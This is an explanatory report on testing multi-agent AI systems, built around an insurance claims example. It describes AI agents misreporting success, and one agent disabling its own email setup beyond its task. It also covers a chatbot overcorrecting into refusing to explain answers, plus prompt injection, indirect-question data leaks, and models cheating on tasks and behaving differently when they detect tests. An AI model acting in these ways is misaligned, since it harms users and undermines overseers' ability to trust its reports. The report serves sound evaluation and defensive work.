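loss = faulted runs that failed although the matching clean run succeeded ÷ all faulted runs whose matching clean run succeeded

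Suppose the agents handle 190 of 200 claims correctly. Testers then inflate the amount in all 200 claims, and 19 of those 190 now lead to a wrong payment. The loss is 10%, and the system contained the fault in the other 90%. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the loss was about 97% for the single chain and 37% to 62%, depending on the model, for the arrangement with a second path.

Recovery is the share of runs that finish the task correctly despite an error. If the invoice check holds an inflated payment, the system has contained the fault, but it has not recovered until the customer receives the right amount. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that agents recovered from between 3.3% and 25.9% of malformed tool calls, depending on the model. Some noticed that the intended change had not happened and tried again, while others compared their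 call with the format the tool required. Testers can also measure how long a manager takes to trace a wrong payment to its source, which Reid and colleagues call the time to discovery.

Amplification is the size of the effect divided by the size of the fault. If an invoice inflated by $4,320 causes one overpayment of $4,320, the amplification is 1. If the assessment agent then uses that claim as a precedent and overpays ten other claims by $4,320 each, the amplification is 11.

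Delays can grow in the same way. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) delayed a single model call by one second in ChatDev, a system of agents that write software together. The job took 48.1 seconds longer on average, but the median increase was 13.9 seconds, so a few very slow runs raised the average. Delaying a message between agents by one second added 59.2 seconds on average, with a median of 6.6. Some of this may be ordinary variation, since agents can take a longer route on any run. The insurer needs several runs without a fault to know how much the times normally vary.

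Once testers know that a fault spreads, they can look for the agent that contributes most to the spread. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared normal and faulted runs and measured how much of a change in each agent's input reached its output. They combined these measurements along the path between agents. For example, if the coverage agent passes on half of an error and the assessment agent doubles what it receives, the error should leave the pair at its original size.

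These predictions ranked test conditions in much the same order as the measured effects, with a correlation of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. A simpler model that predicted the final effect directly reached 0.47. Giving extra evidence to the agent the method identified as weakest raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points, and the system processed 16% more text. The tasks were questions with known answers, and the score measures changes in text, so the insurer would still have to measure the money lost.

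### Rewording, attacks and automatic test generation

Testers can also check whether a system is fragile by rewording the agents' instructions without changing their meaning, as Reid and colleagues suggest. If the error rate rises from 1% to 4% when "pay the approved amount" becomes "send the customer the amount approved", the first result depended on the original wording. Testers who then choose the best of several wordings should test it again on new claims, because it may have scored best partly by luck.

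A system that gives the same result every time may still fail when a tool breaks. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) therefore scores consistency, robustness and fault tolerance separately.

In adversarial testing, also called red teaming, testers try to make the system fail. They might give two agents contradictory goals or withhold a fact that one of them needs. Reid and colleagues recommend that these testers work independently of the developers or receive rewards for finding real faults, since developers have deadlines to meet.

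People can write only so many attacks, so Feng and colleagues built VERA to automate the work. A language model sorted the contents of about 800 research papers into 124 risks, 77 attack methods and 30 kinds of environment. A model then combined one from each category to form specific goals, such as exposing protected passwords through a code-hosting service. Removing impossible combinations and duplicates left 39,078 candidate goals, from which the system produced 1,600 working test cases. Each case includes a program that checks whether the harm occurred. The insurer could copy VERA's sandbox and tool gateway.

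In July 2026, Feng and colleagues reported on attacks against four agent products: Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw and Hermes. Attacks that used only user messages succeeded in 90.6% of runs on average, and the rate was 93.9% when the attacker could also alter tool replies. Without an attack, the agents completed 70.5% of the same tasks.

These rates apply to a persistent attacker who adapts to each reply, so they do not predict how often an ordinary customer would cause harm. The models included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, which their developers have since replaced. The figure for ordinary tasks is lower partly because the agent had to get every required step right, while a single harmful action counted as a successful attack.

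An unreliable agent can also look safe. OpenClaw resisted message attacks best, with a success rate of 82.8%, but completed only 58.0% of ordinary tasks. Feng and colleagues attribute this partly to failures in the surrounding software, which count as failed attacks. The insurer should therefore report attack results next to the share of ordinary claims that the agents complete.

VERA may miss some harm. A language model writes the checking programs, and a badly written program could miss a violation. The check also does not run when the attacking agent reports failure, so any harm in those runs goes unrecorded.

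VERA tests agents one at a time. *FLARE* (2026) explains that generating tests for several agents is harder because the range of possible behaviour is very large and developers scatter the description of what each agent should do across prompts, code comments and settings. The insurer can get some of that description from the hazard log. A language model could combine each hazard with each attack method and each place where outside text enters the system, and claims handlers could discard the implausible results.

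### How many runs are enough

Suppose a failure affects one claim in 1,000, or two a week. If p is the failure rate, the chance that one run goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent runs all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the failure occurs in 0.1% of runs, the insurer would have a 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26% chance of seeing it at least once in 300 runs and a 74% chance of a clean test.

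The same formula gives the highest failure rate that is reasonably consistent with a clean test. Statisticians often use the rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a rate of about 3/n, known as the 95% upper bound. After 300 clean runs, the bound is 1%, which still allows about 20 bad claims a week. Reducing it to 0.1%, or two bad claims a week, takes about 3,000 clean runs. If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the insurer would need about 4,700 runs to reach 0.1%.

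Suppose the insurer now runs the three tests in the hazard log. The invoice check holds 193 of the 200 inflated amounts and 12 of the 1,800 correct claims, so it passes. In the second test, no money goes to a false account. The third test allows no double payments, and it fails because the payment service pays one claim twice after a handler reopened it under a new number. Engineers change the service to recognise the original number, then repeat all 400 claims, because the earlier runs tested a different system and no longer count.

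None of the 200 attempts with false account numbers succeeded, but the upper bound on the success rate is still 3/200, or 1.5%. If one claim in 1,000 contains a false account number, the insurer receives about 104 such claims a year, and up to about three could succeed every two years. This assumes that the artificial attempts resemble real ones and that thieves do not try more often than this.

The insurer would have learned far less about this control by testing random claims. A sample of 3,000 would contain only about three false account numbers, so a test with no failures would provide almost no evidence of how the control handles them. Reid and colleagues warn against treating a lack of failures as proof that none will occur, and for rare harms they recommend adversarial tests instead of repeating tests many times under normal conditions.

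The formulas also assume that runs are independent. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 30 claims that the agents process ten times each. Repeated runs show whether the agents are consistent, but they reveal little about claims that testers left out. Statisticians estimate the number of independent runs that would be worth as much:

total runs ÷ (1 + (runs per claim − 1) × correlation)

The correlation is 0 if runs on the same claim are no more alike than runs on different claims, and 1 if they always give the same result. At a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs give only as much information as 300 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 55, independent runs. The upper bound rises from 1% to about 5.5%, so there could be up to about 110 bad claims a week. Zhou and colleagues accounted for this by grouping all the runs of each task when they calculated their margins of error.

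A shared case file can also connect different claims. If an agent saves a wrong rule in the file, it may affect every later claim, so a simulated week of 2,000 claims is a single trial of whether such a rule takes hold. Even if ten simulated weeks, each with its own file, showed no such failure, the problem could still arise in about one week in four. Testers can learn more by planting a wrong rule and watching whether it spreads.

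An error rate is easier to judge against an alternative. Reid and colleagues recommend comparing the system with a single agent and, where possible, with a human team. Suppose the four agents overpay 9 of 1,000 test claims, one agent doing the whole job overpays 10, and human handlers overpay 12. Differences this small could be due to chance, so the insurer would have no evidence that four agents are more accurate than one. A single agent would also have no handoffs to test. Live rates may differ from these sandbox rates.

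### Scoring the traces

The insurer can score most payments with fixed rules, because the testers invented the claims and know the right answers. A program can read the simulated bank's records and compare each payment with the correct amount. VERA checks such records first, then the tool calls. It considers what the agent wrote only when neither is enough to decide the result, or when the text itself is harmful, such as a reply that contains a password.

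Rules work less well for checking a letter that refuses a claim, because the letter may contain the right policy number and still give a misleading reason. A claims handler can recognise this, but the insurer would need an LLM judge to check every letter. Reid and colleagues recommend first comparing the judge's verdicts with people's on a representative sample of traces. Testers should repeat the comparison if the tasks, the connections between agents, the models or the judge change.

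A judge can have high accuracy and still be useless. If 2% of letters are misleading, a judge that approves every letter is 98% accurate. Testers should therefore measure separately what share of misleading letters the judge catches and what share of good ones it wrongly flags. Suppose it catches 90% of misleading letters and flags 5% of good ones. Among 3,000 letters, 60 are misleading, and the judge catches 54 of them. It also flags 147 good letters, so only 27% of its 201 warnings are correct.

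The insurer can still estimate the true rate:

(share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate) = (6.7% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) = 2%

The estimate's accuracy depends on the two measured rates. A random sample of 200 letters would contain about four bad ones, too few to measure the judge's catch rate, so testers should add more bad letters. If they add 30 and the judge catches them all, it could still miss up to about 10% of similar letters.

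A judge that works well on one set of traces may do badly on another. Feng and colleagues tested guard models, which classify an agent's behaviour as safe or unsafe. LlamaGuard3 caught only 25.8% of the unsafe cases from VERA. A model they trained on VERA's data was 93.0% accurate on VERA but only 61.7% accurate on R-Judge, another collection of cases. The insurer should therefore test a judge on traces from its own agents.

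A judge that runs on the same model as the assessment agent can make the same mistakes, such as reading a handwritten 1 as a 7 and approving the wrong amount. Reid and colleagues add that a judge may approve work too readily, and that if developers use its scores to improve the agents, the agents may learn to exploit its weaknesses. For payments, giving the judge the correct amount from the test data removes the problem of shared mistakes. For letters, using a different model as the judge may help, but people should still read a sample that includes letters the judge approved.

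Checking one model against another saves money but only partly solves this problem. Yu and colleagues chose cheaper models to score their runs by comparing them with GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, which judged the same answers under two prompts. A judge that gives the same scores under both prompts is consistent, but it could be making the same mistake both times.

### Testing the people who approve payments

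The invoice check only holds a suspicious payment. A claims handler then decides whether to release it, so the test must include the handlers. Reid and colleagues recommend placing known errors in the approval queue and counting how many of them people catch. If testers use past cases instead of invented ones, they first need reviewers with plenty of time to establish the right answers. They can then compare those answers with handlers' decisions under a normal workload.

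Suppose testers place 40 inflated payments among 800 held payments, and handlers working at normal speed catch 30, or 75%. With only 40 inflated payments in the test, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 86%. Other handlers with no time limit catch 38 of the same 40, which suggests that workload explains most of the misses.

In the earlier test, the invoice check held 193 of 200 inflated amounts, or 96.5%. If handlers stop 75% of those, the check and the handlers together stop only 72% of all 200. The insurer would still pay more than a quarter of the inflated amounts, even though the check passed its own test. Showing the invoice total beside the proposed payment might help, and testers can find out by repeating the exercise with new errors.

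Reid and colleagues also advise capping each reviewer's workload. The insurer could double the number of held payments in one test and record how long each waits, how long handlers spend on it and how many errors they catch. If handlers catch fewer errors as the queue grows, the insurer can add staff or slow the agents down. Testers can also ask handlers to explain, from the records of completed claims, what happened and where someone could have intervened. A handler who cannot follow the record is unlikely to spot an error that began three agents earlier.

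Handlers may do better in these tests than in their daily work, because they have more reason to stay alert when one payment in 20 is wrong than when one in 500 is. Making the known errors rarer would be more realistic, but at one in 500 the handlers would have to review 20,000 payments to see 40 errors.

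## What published trials have found

Organisations rarely publish tests like the insurer's. Most results that companies and governments have released concern single agents or small groups, while trials with many agents come mainly from researchers and AI developers. These trials still reveal failures that reviewers would probably have missed by reading only the design documents.

### Computer-use agents in Singapore

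In August 2025, Google and three Singapore government agencies began a four-month trial of computer-use agents, which operate a web browser by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. The agencies were the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA), IMDA and GovTech, which develops the government's digital services (CSA, *AI Agents*, 2026). Google and the agencies called the programme the AI Agents Sandbox, although the agents used some real chatbots as well as staging copies. The participants discussed having several agents review one another's work, but the published results are for agents working alone.

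One agent checked government websites and found the inactive pages, filler text and incorrect staging addresses that testers had planted. Another task was to test chatbots for safety by entering harmful prompts and recording the replies. Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore AI Agents Sandbox Reveals Efficiency Gains but Also Significant Risks* reports that the agent entered prompts almost without error, even in different languages and formats. It had more trouble copying long replies, which IMDA attributes to the agent's reliance on screenshots. Early in the trial, the model's own content filters interrupted the test by blocking the harmful prompts.

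The agents also helped people apply for social assistance. Testers gave the agent personal details that the application did not require, to see whether it would leave them out. It included them in what IMDA calls "a significant number of cases". The record of its reasoning showed that it sometimes judged the details relevant and sometimes assumed that it had to enter everything it had received.

A desk review could have predicted that an agent might share too much, but not why this one did. The remedy depends on the cause. An agent that misjudges relevance may need a list of permitted details, whereas one that treats every detail as required may only need a clearer instruction. The insurer could run the same test with a burst-pipe claim in which the customer mentions a divorce, and check whether the intake agent copies that into the case file.

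The agents sometimes followed instructions from the wrong source. When testers had a malicious chatbot tell the agent to open other web addresses, the agent sometimes did. On the social assistance website, the agent occasionally went to a potentially malicious site because it mistook text on the page for an instruction. IMDA suggests restricting which websites an agent can open, but does not report retesting with that restriction in place.

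Google had a commercial interest in the results. Singapore's digital minister announced in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Google Cloud's AI Asia Event* that Google would give agencies early access to its computer-use tool, Project Mariner. The ministry later presented the findings in *Google and Singapore Expand Partnership to Accelerate AI Impact*, an announcement about its wider work with the company. The reported failures are therefore more persuasive than the praise, because neither Google nor the government had much reason to exaggerate them. But the two agencies' summaries give no failure rates, so the insurer cannot use them to estimate how often its own agents would overshare.

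### City Developments' management chatbot

City Developments, a Singapore property group, runs a system closer to the claims example because its agents pass work to one another. Managers use a phone app to ask about the group's residential, commercial, hospitality and finance data. A supervisor agent checks the user's role and passes the question to an agent for the relevant domain. If the user's role doesn't allow access to that domain, the supervisor should block the question before any agent retrieves data.

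AI Verify Foundation's *CityInsights* (2026) describes how a consultancy, Knovel Engineering, tested the system before launch. Knovel used seven accounts with different permissions and four data domains, giving 28 combinations. Testers logged in with restricted accounts and asked for data those accounts were not permitted to access. For example, a user with access only to property data might ask about a hotel's fourth-quarter revenue. They then compared the answers with those given to authorised users.

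The system generally refused direct requests, and it refused an indirect request made at the start of a new session. But it complied when a tester asked several legitimate questions before making the same indirect request. Neither the long conversation nor the indirect wording was enough on its own. Testers also obtained restricted data by offering partly correct information, which the system then confirmed or corrected.

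Reviewers reading the design would have found an access rule that already prohibited all this. The weakness was probably in how the supervisor applied the rule, since it had to work out what a question was about before checking the user's rights. An ordinary program that checked those rights each time an agent requested data would not depend on the question's wording.

Knovel also reported inconsistent numbers, although its main example is weak. The system gave the average time until a property's leases expired as 0.02 years in one answer and 0.0177 years in another, but these figures agree when rounded to two decimal places. More seriously, the system sometimes answered "unknown" when the database contained the value.

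City Developments repaired the system and Knovel tested it again. The leak was fixed and the numbers were consistent, but the system now refused to explain how it reached its answers, which it had done properly before. Knovel attributed this to an overcorrection. The testers would have missed the fault if they had repeated only the failed cases. For the same reason, the insurer should rerun its tests of correct payments after it tightens a control.

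The study covered about 1,000 interactions but includes no count of how many failed or how many the testers repeated after the repair. Spread evenly over the 28 combinations, 1,000 interactions would give about 36 for each. If all 36 passed, the upper bound on the failure rate would still be about 8%, by the formula used for the claims tests. The actual number of interactions per combination was probably lower, because some tested accuracy or other kinds of attack.

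The work took City Developments about 50 hours and Knovel about 240, including the second round, or a little over seven weeks of full-time work for one person. Knovel ran the tests in a secured production environment. Testing in production is easier to justify for a system that mainly answers questions than for one that pays claims. Knovel sells such tests, so it benefits from an account in which testing finds a serious fault and confirms the repair.

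### What subject experts add

Knovel's testers said their lack of finance expertise made it harder to write effective attacks. Other testers had already had this problem in the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which AI Verify Foundation and IMDA launched in February 2025. The pilot paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, across ten industries. IMDA's *Singapore Unveils Insights from World's First Technical Testing of Real World Applications* (2025) reports that the risks often depended on the industry, use, culture, language and organisation. It recommends involving subject experts throughout an application's life.

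One of Knovel's tests in the pilot examined a productivity assistant for HTX, Singapore's Home Team Science and Technology Agency. According to AI Verify Foundation's *HTX x Knovel* (2025), the models often drew conclusions from the material instead of quoting it, and the testers found it hard to tell useful inferences from fabrications. The insurer would have the same difficulty if a customer reported a wet carpet and the assessment agent wrote "damage consistent with a burst pipe". An experienced claims handler could judge whether the evidence supported that conclusion, but a software tester might not be able to.

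The recommendation comes from the participants' experience, and IMDA reports no comparison of tests with and without experts. The pilot also provides little evidence about groups of agents. Most of its 17 applications, listed in AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium*, were chatbots, assistants or tools for writing and summarising. Only one title, for a scam and fact checker, mentions an agentic workflow.

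Siew (2025), in *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents, detect prompt injections*, reports that IMDA added AI agents to the pilot's successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. Knovel tested City Developments' system in the sandbox. Another sandbox case study, *AGILTrust*, covers a platform that looks for misinformation in text, video, audio and images. The study concludes that organisations should test safeguards in the complete application, because a safeguard can disrupt the work by causing refusals or empty outputs.

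### Routine office tasks

Agents can also leak data when nobody is trying to trick them. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea. Three agents, each working alone, attempted 12 routine tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival or processing a refund. None was fully correct and fully safe on every task. They often finished the task but opened information they did not need or sent information to the wrong person.

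The institutes agreed on the tasks and the scoring, then built two separate test environments to see whether the environment affected the findings. Most tools ran as local copies without internet access, but the testers used a real workspace for the messaging service Slack because it was hard to reproduce. They left irrelevant files and old records in the environment so that each agent had to decide what to open. A language model played the user and gave short answers, as a busy person might.

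Each task had five to 15 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether any email contained a software access key. If an agent never sent the email, the testers marked that criterion as not applicable instead of safe. They also tracked how often this happened, since an agent that fails early may never reach the risky step. The insurer can score its letters the same way. If the agents fail to write 40 of 100 letters, and six of the other 60 disclose private details, the leak rate is 6 ÷ 60, or 10%. Counting the missing letters as safe would reduce it to 6%.

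This test reveals leaks that a list of permissions cannot. An agent may be allowed to read a personnel file and to send email, and still put the wrong part of the file into an email. Baek and colleagues also observed agents whose claims did not match their actions. In some conversations, the simulated user began to act as if it were the agent, so testers need to check both sides of the trace before they attribute a failure to the agent.

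### A simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that represent different parties, which none of the trials above did. The claims system would include such agents if customers sent their own AI assistants. The researchers, mostly at Microsoft, built a market in which customers' assistant agents bought meals or building services from agents that represented businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The customers, businesses and money were all artificial, and the researchers ran each experiment five times.

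They measured how much each customer gained from a purchase:

gain = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the value at twice the average price of the items, so a meal with an average price of $10 has a value of $20. A customer who pays $9 for the right meal gains $11, and one who pays $9 for the wrong meal loses $9.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the search tool supplied the three best matches, but did worse when they had to search for themselves. Longer lists of results also led to poorer choices. Increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced customers' total gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it might have done better with more.

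Every model chose the first offer it received 60% to 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues estimate that this gave fast businesses a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although in the least biased case the first offer was only 4.5 times as likely to be chosen as the third. These rates do not measure customers' losses, because a customer loses nothing by accepting the first offer if no better one follows.

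The agents' instructions told them to find a business that met every requirement at the lowest price, so a reviewer reading them would have had no reason to suspect a preference for speed. The fault showed only when offers arrived one after another. If the insurer's assessment agent collects quotes from three repairers, testers can delay the cheapest quote and see whether the agent waits for it.

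Some businesses tried to manipulate the assistants with false awards, invented reviews, warnings about competitors or hidden instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this. GPT-4o and two small open models were much more vulnerable, and hidden instructions often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business. But Sonnet 4.5, like some other models, always accepted the first offer under some conditions, a weakness that a test limited to attacks would have missed.

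Microsoft published the software, so other researchers can repeat the experiments with newer models. The market was static, and the agents could not learn from earlier purchases. Real businesses would probably notice the advantage of speed and change their agents to exploit it.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with real people instead of artificial customers. The researchers, many of them at Northeastern University, ran six agents continuously and invited 20 AI researchers to use or attack them over two weeks. Four agents used the open model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, lasting memory, and access to email and a group chat. The agents had no limits on how they used their tools and could rewrite their own instructions.

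In one case, a researcher who was not the agent's owner emailed it a secret and asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed resetting the whole email account, and the researcher approved. The agent then removed its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone, but its owner could still read the message on the email provider's website. Reviewers could have found the missing delete tool in a desk review, but they would hardly have predicted that the agent would disable its email instead.

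In another case, a researcher invented an urgent technical problem and persuaded an agent to hand over a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher. The agent then supplied the full text of nine unrelated messages. A different agent refused to reveal a social security number from an email, but when the researcher asked for the whole email, it disclosed the number along with bank and medical details.

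Shapira and colleagues present 11 such cases, including some in which unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. They also report failed attacks, including one in which an agent refused to help with forged emails. They aimed to show that serious failures can happen, for which one example is enough, and did not estimate how often they do. The agents had far more freedom than an insurer should give them. Because the scheduling software was faulty, people also had to prompt most of the agents' actions, so the trial provides less evidence about agents running unattended than readers might expect from the setup.

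The virtual machines protected the researchers' computers, but the agents could still reach the public internet, so the trial was not fully sandboxed. One agent posted an account of the email incident on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and an outside agent then added it to a list of "arrests". The closed network specified for the claims sandbox would have blocked the post.

### A thousand agents on one proof

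*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes the largest of these groups, 1,000 agents that Anthropic assigned to reproduce a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. One agent led the other 999. They finished in 28.7 hours without direction from a researcher, although they began with 47 smaller results that an earlier team of agents had proved.

Each agent worked in its own sandbox without internet access and could reach only a gateway to the language model, a shared database and the shared proof files. An automatic classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed all the agents' actions offline. Anthropic combined these measures because it considers no single one enough to contain a team of agents.

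Anthropic ran the team at different sizes. When about 100 agents shared one machine, the company had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. It then gave each agent its own small virtual machine. To calculate the shared machine's limits in advance, engineers would have needed to know how much work the agents would start at once. The insurer can look for similar limits by testing its claims system at the volume it expects after a storm.

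In Anthropic's first attempts at the proof, agents lost track of what the others had done and stopped working together effectively. A platform that linked each unfinished statement to its parts solved this problem. In the later run, agents instead used a general-purpose database to claim tasks and record finished work.

Martin calls the run a "toy experiment", and it demonstrated what the agents could do rather than testing them before launch. The task suited them unusually well because software could check every step of the proof, which it cannot do for a refusal letter. Anthropic published the account to accompany its new model, so the choice of a task that ended in success is unsurprising.

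### Which failures recur

The table compares the six trials that describe particular agents.

| Trial | Run by | Agents | Environment | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-service tasks | Google and three Singapore agencies | Single computer-use agents | Websites and chatbots, some of them staging copies | Including unnecessary personal details |
| Management chatbot | Knovel, for City Developments | A supervisor and domain agents | Secured production system | Disclosing restricted data after legitimate questions |
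| Office tasks | Singapore and Korea AI safety institutes | Three agents, tested separately | Mostly local copies of real tools | Mishandling data while completing the task |
| Simulated market | Mostly Microsoft researchers | Up to 400, for customers and businesses | Artificial market | Accepting the first offer |
| Live laboratory | Academic and independent researchers | Six, with several owners | Virtual machines with internet access | Obeying people without authority |
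| Mathematical proof | Anthropic | Up to 1,000 | Closed sandboxes with a shared database | Overloading a shared machine |

Agents overshared information in the public-service, chatbot, office and laboratory trials, although they did very different work. In the chatbot and laboratory trials, agents that refused a direct request gave the same kind of information to someone who asked indirectly. The insurer's leak tests should therefore include ordinary conversations that lead up to an indirect question. A tester could ask about a car repair several times before asking how the other driver's injuries would affect the settlement.

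Agents falsely reported success in the laboratory and the office tasks, which is another reason to score payments using the simulated bank's records. Agents also obeyed instructions hidden in outside text in the public-service trial and the market, which supports the insurer's decision to take account numbers only from a record the agents cannot edit.

Some results depended heavily on the model. In the market trial, hidden instructions redirected all of one model's payments but had almost no effect on another model. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Newer models also do better at some group tasks. Anthropic found that its strongest model combined scattered facts more reliably than its older ones. The insurer should therefore rerun the tests rather than rely on the old failure rates.

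A better model would not remove every fault. It still could not delete an email without a suitable tool, and 100 copies of it could still exhaust a shared machine. City Developments provides the clearest example of a repair followed by a retest. The 1,000 agents finished after Anthropic moved to separate machines, but the evidence does not isolate the effect of the new machines from that of other changes.

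### What organisations leave out

Companies seldom publish tests that ended badly. AI Verify Foundation's compendium lists 30 case studies from 2025 and 2026. Four of them do not name the organisation that used the AI, including one about a multinational insurer's road safety chatbot. At an industry meeting on agents, AI Verify Foundation heard that the bank OCBC had cut a three-day process for taking on clients to 30 minutes, and that CheckMate's fact checker was 98% accurate. Its summary of the meeting mentions general risks but describes no failed test.

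Companies that disclose a failure tend to describe the repair as well. Cyber Sierra, which sells agents that fill in security questionnaires, told IMDA that an early version made mistakes because it relied on expired documents, and explained how it had organised the documents so that agents used only current ones. Such accounts are useful, but they leave out faults that nobody could repair and systems that companies abandoned after testing.

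Companies have understandable reasons not to publish their failed tests, since a detailed account of an unrepaired weakness could help an attacker, and even a repaired one could worry customers. Researchers have the opposite incentive, because an experiment that exposes a dramatic failure is easier to publish than one in which nothing goes wrong. The public record therefore contains many successful products and alarming experiments, but the insurer cannot use it to work out how often systems like its own fail before launch. If the insurer buys its agents from a supplier, it can ask to see the failed tests in confidence, along with the changes that followed and the retest results.

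## How far sandbox results predict live behaviour

Suppose the insurer runs the whole claims system in its sandbox and finds that 0.5% of payments are wrong. The test used invented customers, a simulated bank and only the storms the testers thought to include, so the error rate among real customers could be higher or lower. The insurer has to estimate that rate before it has any live results.

### Five questions about a test

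Whether a test is valid depends on what people want to conclude from it. In 2025, Reid and colleagues set out five kinds of validity, each of which gives the insurer a question to ask about its sandbox.

| Kind of validity | Question | In the claims sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover the relevant cases? | Do the artificial claims include shared policies, reopened claims and the rush after a storm? |
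| Criterion | Do the results agree with a trusted standard? | Does the LLM judge object to the same letters as experienced claims handlers? |
| Construct | Does the test measure what it claims to measure? | If simulated customers rarely complain, are the letters clear or are the simulated customers too agreeable? |
| External | Do the results carry over to live use? | Will the invoice check hold as many real inflated amounts as artificial ones? |
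| Consequential | What follows if the conclusion is wrong? | How much would the insurer lose before anyone noticed, and could it get the money back? |

Strong evidence on one question cannot make up for weak evidence on another, so Singh and colleagues let a claim about live use be only as strong as the weakest kind of evidence it needs. If the insurer has run its invoice test ten times with nearly the same result, the test is repeatable. But if nobody has compared the artificial invoices with real ones, more runs will not show that the result holds in live use.

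The insurer needs more evidence when a mistake could do more harm. It can correct a misspelt street name with a second letter, but it will rarely recover money from a thief. It could reasonably accept a rough test of its letters and still require the payment test to match the real bank closely before it lets the agents pay anyone.

### Why live results differ

Testers simplify a sandbox to make it practical to build and run, but simplifications such as tidy inputs and shortened tool lists can each hide failures. Reid and colleagues warn that these blind spots compound.

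Short sandbox runs miss behaviour that develops slowly. Suppose the assessment agent sends back every claim whose photographs the intake agent describes as blurred. If the intake agent keeps notes on which claims come back, it may start describing every photograph as clear after some weeks. This behaviour would not appear in the first hour.

Simulated people differ from real ones in ways that are harder to predict. A language model playing a customer replies immediately and stays in character, whereas a real customer may get tired of waiting and file the same claim again, or ask a relative to finish the form. A sandbox can also make agents look worse than they are. For example, the payment agent may fail because the simulated bank returns an error that the real bank never would.

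Statistical bounds on a failure rate allow for luck in which runs happen to fail, but they assume that the simulated runs resemble the real ones. In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran matching trials of AI agents in a simulator and in real smart homes. The simulator passed all 240 trials that involved lights, which by the 3/n rule suggests a failure rate of no more than about 1.25%. But a camera caught 42 failures, each lasting less than a second, that a check of the light's final state could not detect.

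The insurer could miss brief failures in the same way. If an agent corrects a wrong amount within a second, comparing the final records will not reveal the error, but in live use the payment agent might read the wrong amount before the correction.

Sandbox results predict live behaviour even less well when the system interacts with agents from outside the organisation. In 2026, Reid and colleagues distinguished systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations run under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. If an insurance broker's agent files claims under an agreement with the insurer, the insurer can ask for a copy of the agent to test and for notice of any changes, but it has no such agreement with the developers of customers' own assistants.

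### Why more realism can be harder to calibrate

Adding detail to a sandbox may not make it better at predicting how a live system will behave. Reid and colleagues point out that as a simulation becomes more complex, it can look more like a realistic system in general while becoming harder to calibrate to a particular one. Calibrating means adjusting the simulation's settings until its results match real records.

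Suppose a simple claims sandbox has three settings: the share of handwritten invoices, the bank's delay and the share of held payments that handlers release. The insurer can measure all three from its own records. If each setting can take five values, there are 5³ = 125 combinations. A detailed sandbox might have 20 settings, including customers' honesty and patience, which nobody has measured. With five values per setting, it would have 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, combinations.

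Many of those combinations could reproduce last year's error rate, some of them for the wrong reasons. For example, simulated customers who are too honest could offset simulated invoices that are too messy. The error rate would look right until a storm changed the mix of claims. The insurer can reduce this risk by calibrating the sandbox on one set of past claims and checking its predictions on another. It should also compare several results, such as delays and the share of claims that reach a handler, because two errors are less likely to cancel out in all of them.

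### Agents that recognise a test

Even a well-calibrated sandbox can mislead if the agents behave differently because they recognise a test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

Current models are good at telling tests from live use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from live use, and asked them which were which. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random live one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested scored highest among that company's models.

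These scores show what models can do when asked directly, not how often they consider the question unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internals of six models instead and found that all of them represented test and live prompts differently.

The clues that reveal a test are often obvious. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from live use, largely because of cues such as exam-style questions. The insurer's artificial claims would be just as easy to recognise if they were numbered from 1 to 2,600 and all arrived in the same minute.

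There is less agreement on how much this recognition changes behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The author describes the work as very tentative. It took a couple of days and covered a single task. It also measured the effect of telling a model about a test, which is different from the model noticing one itself.

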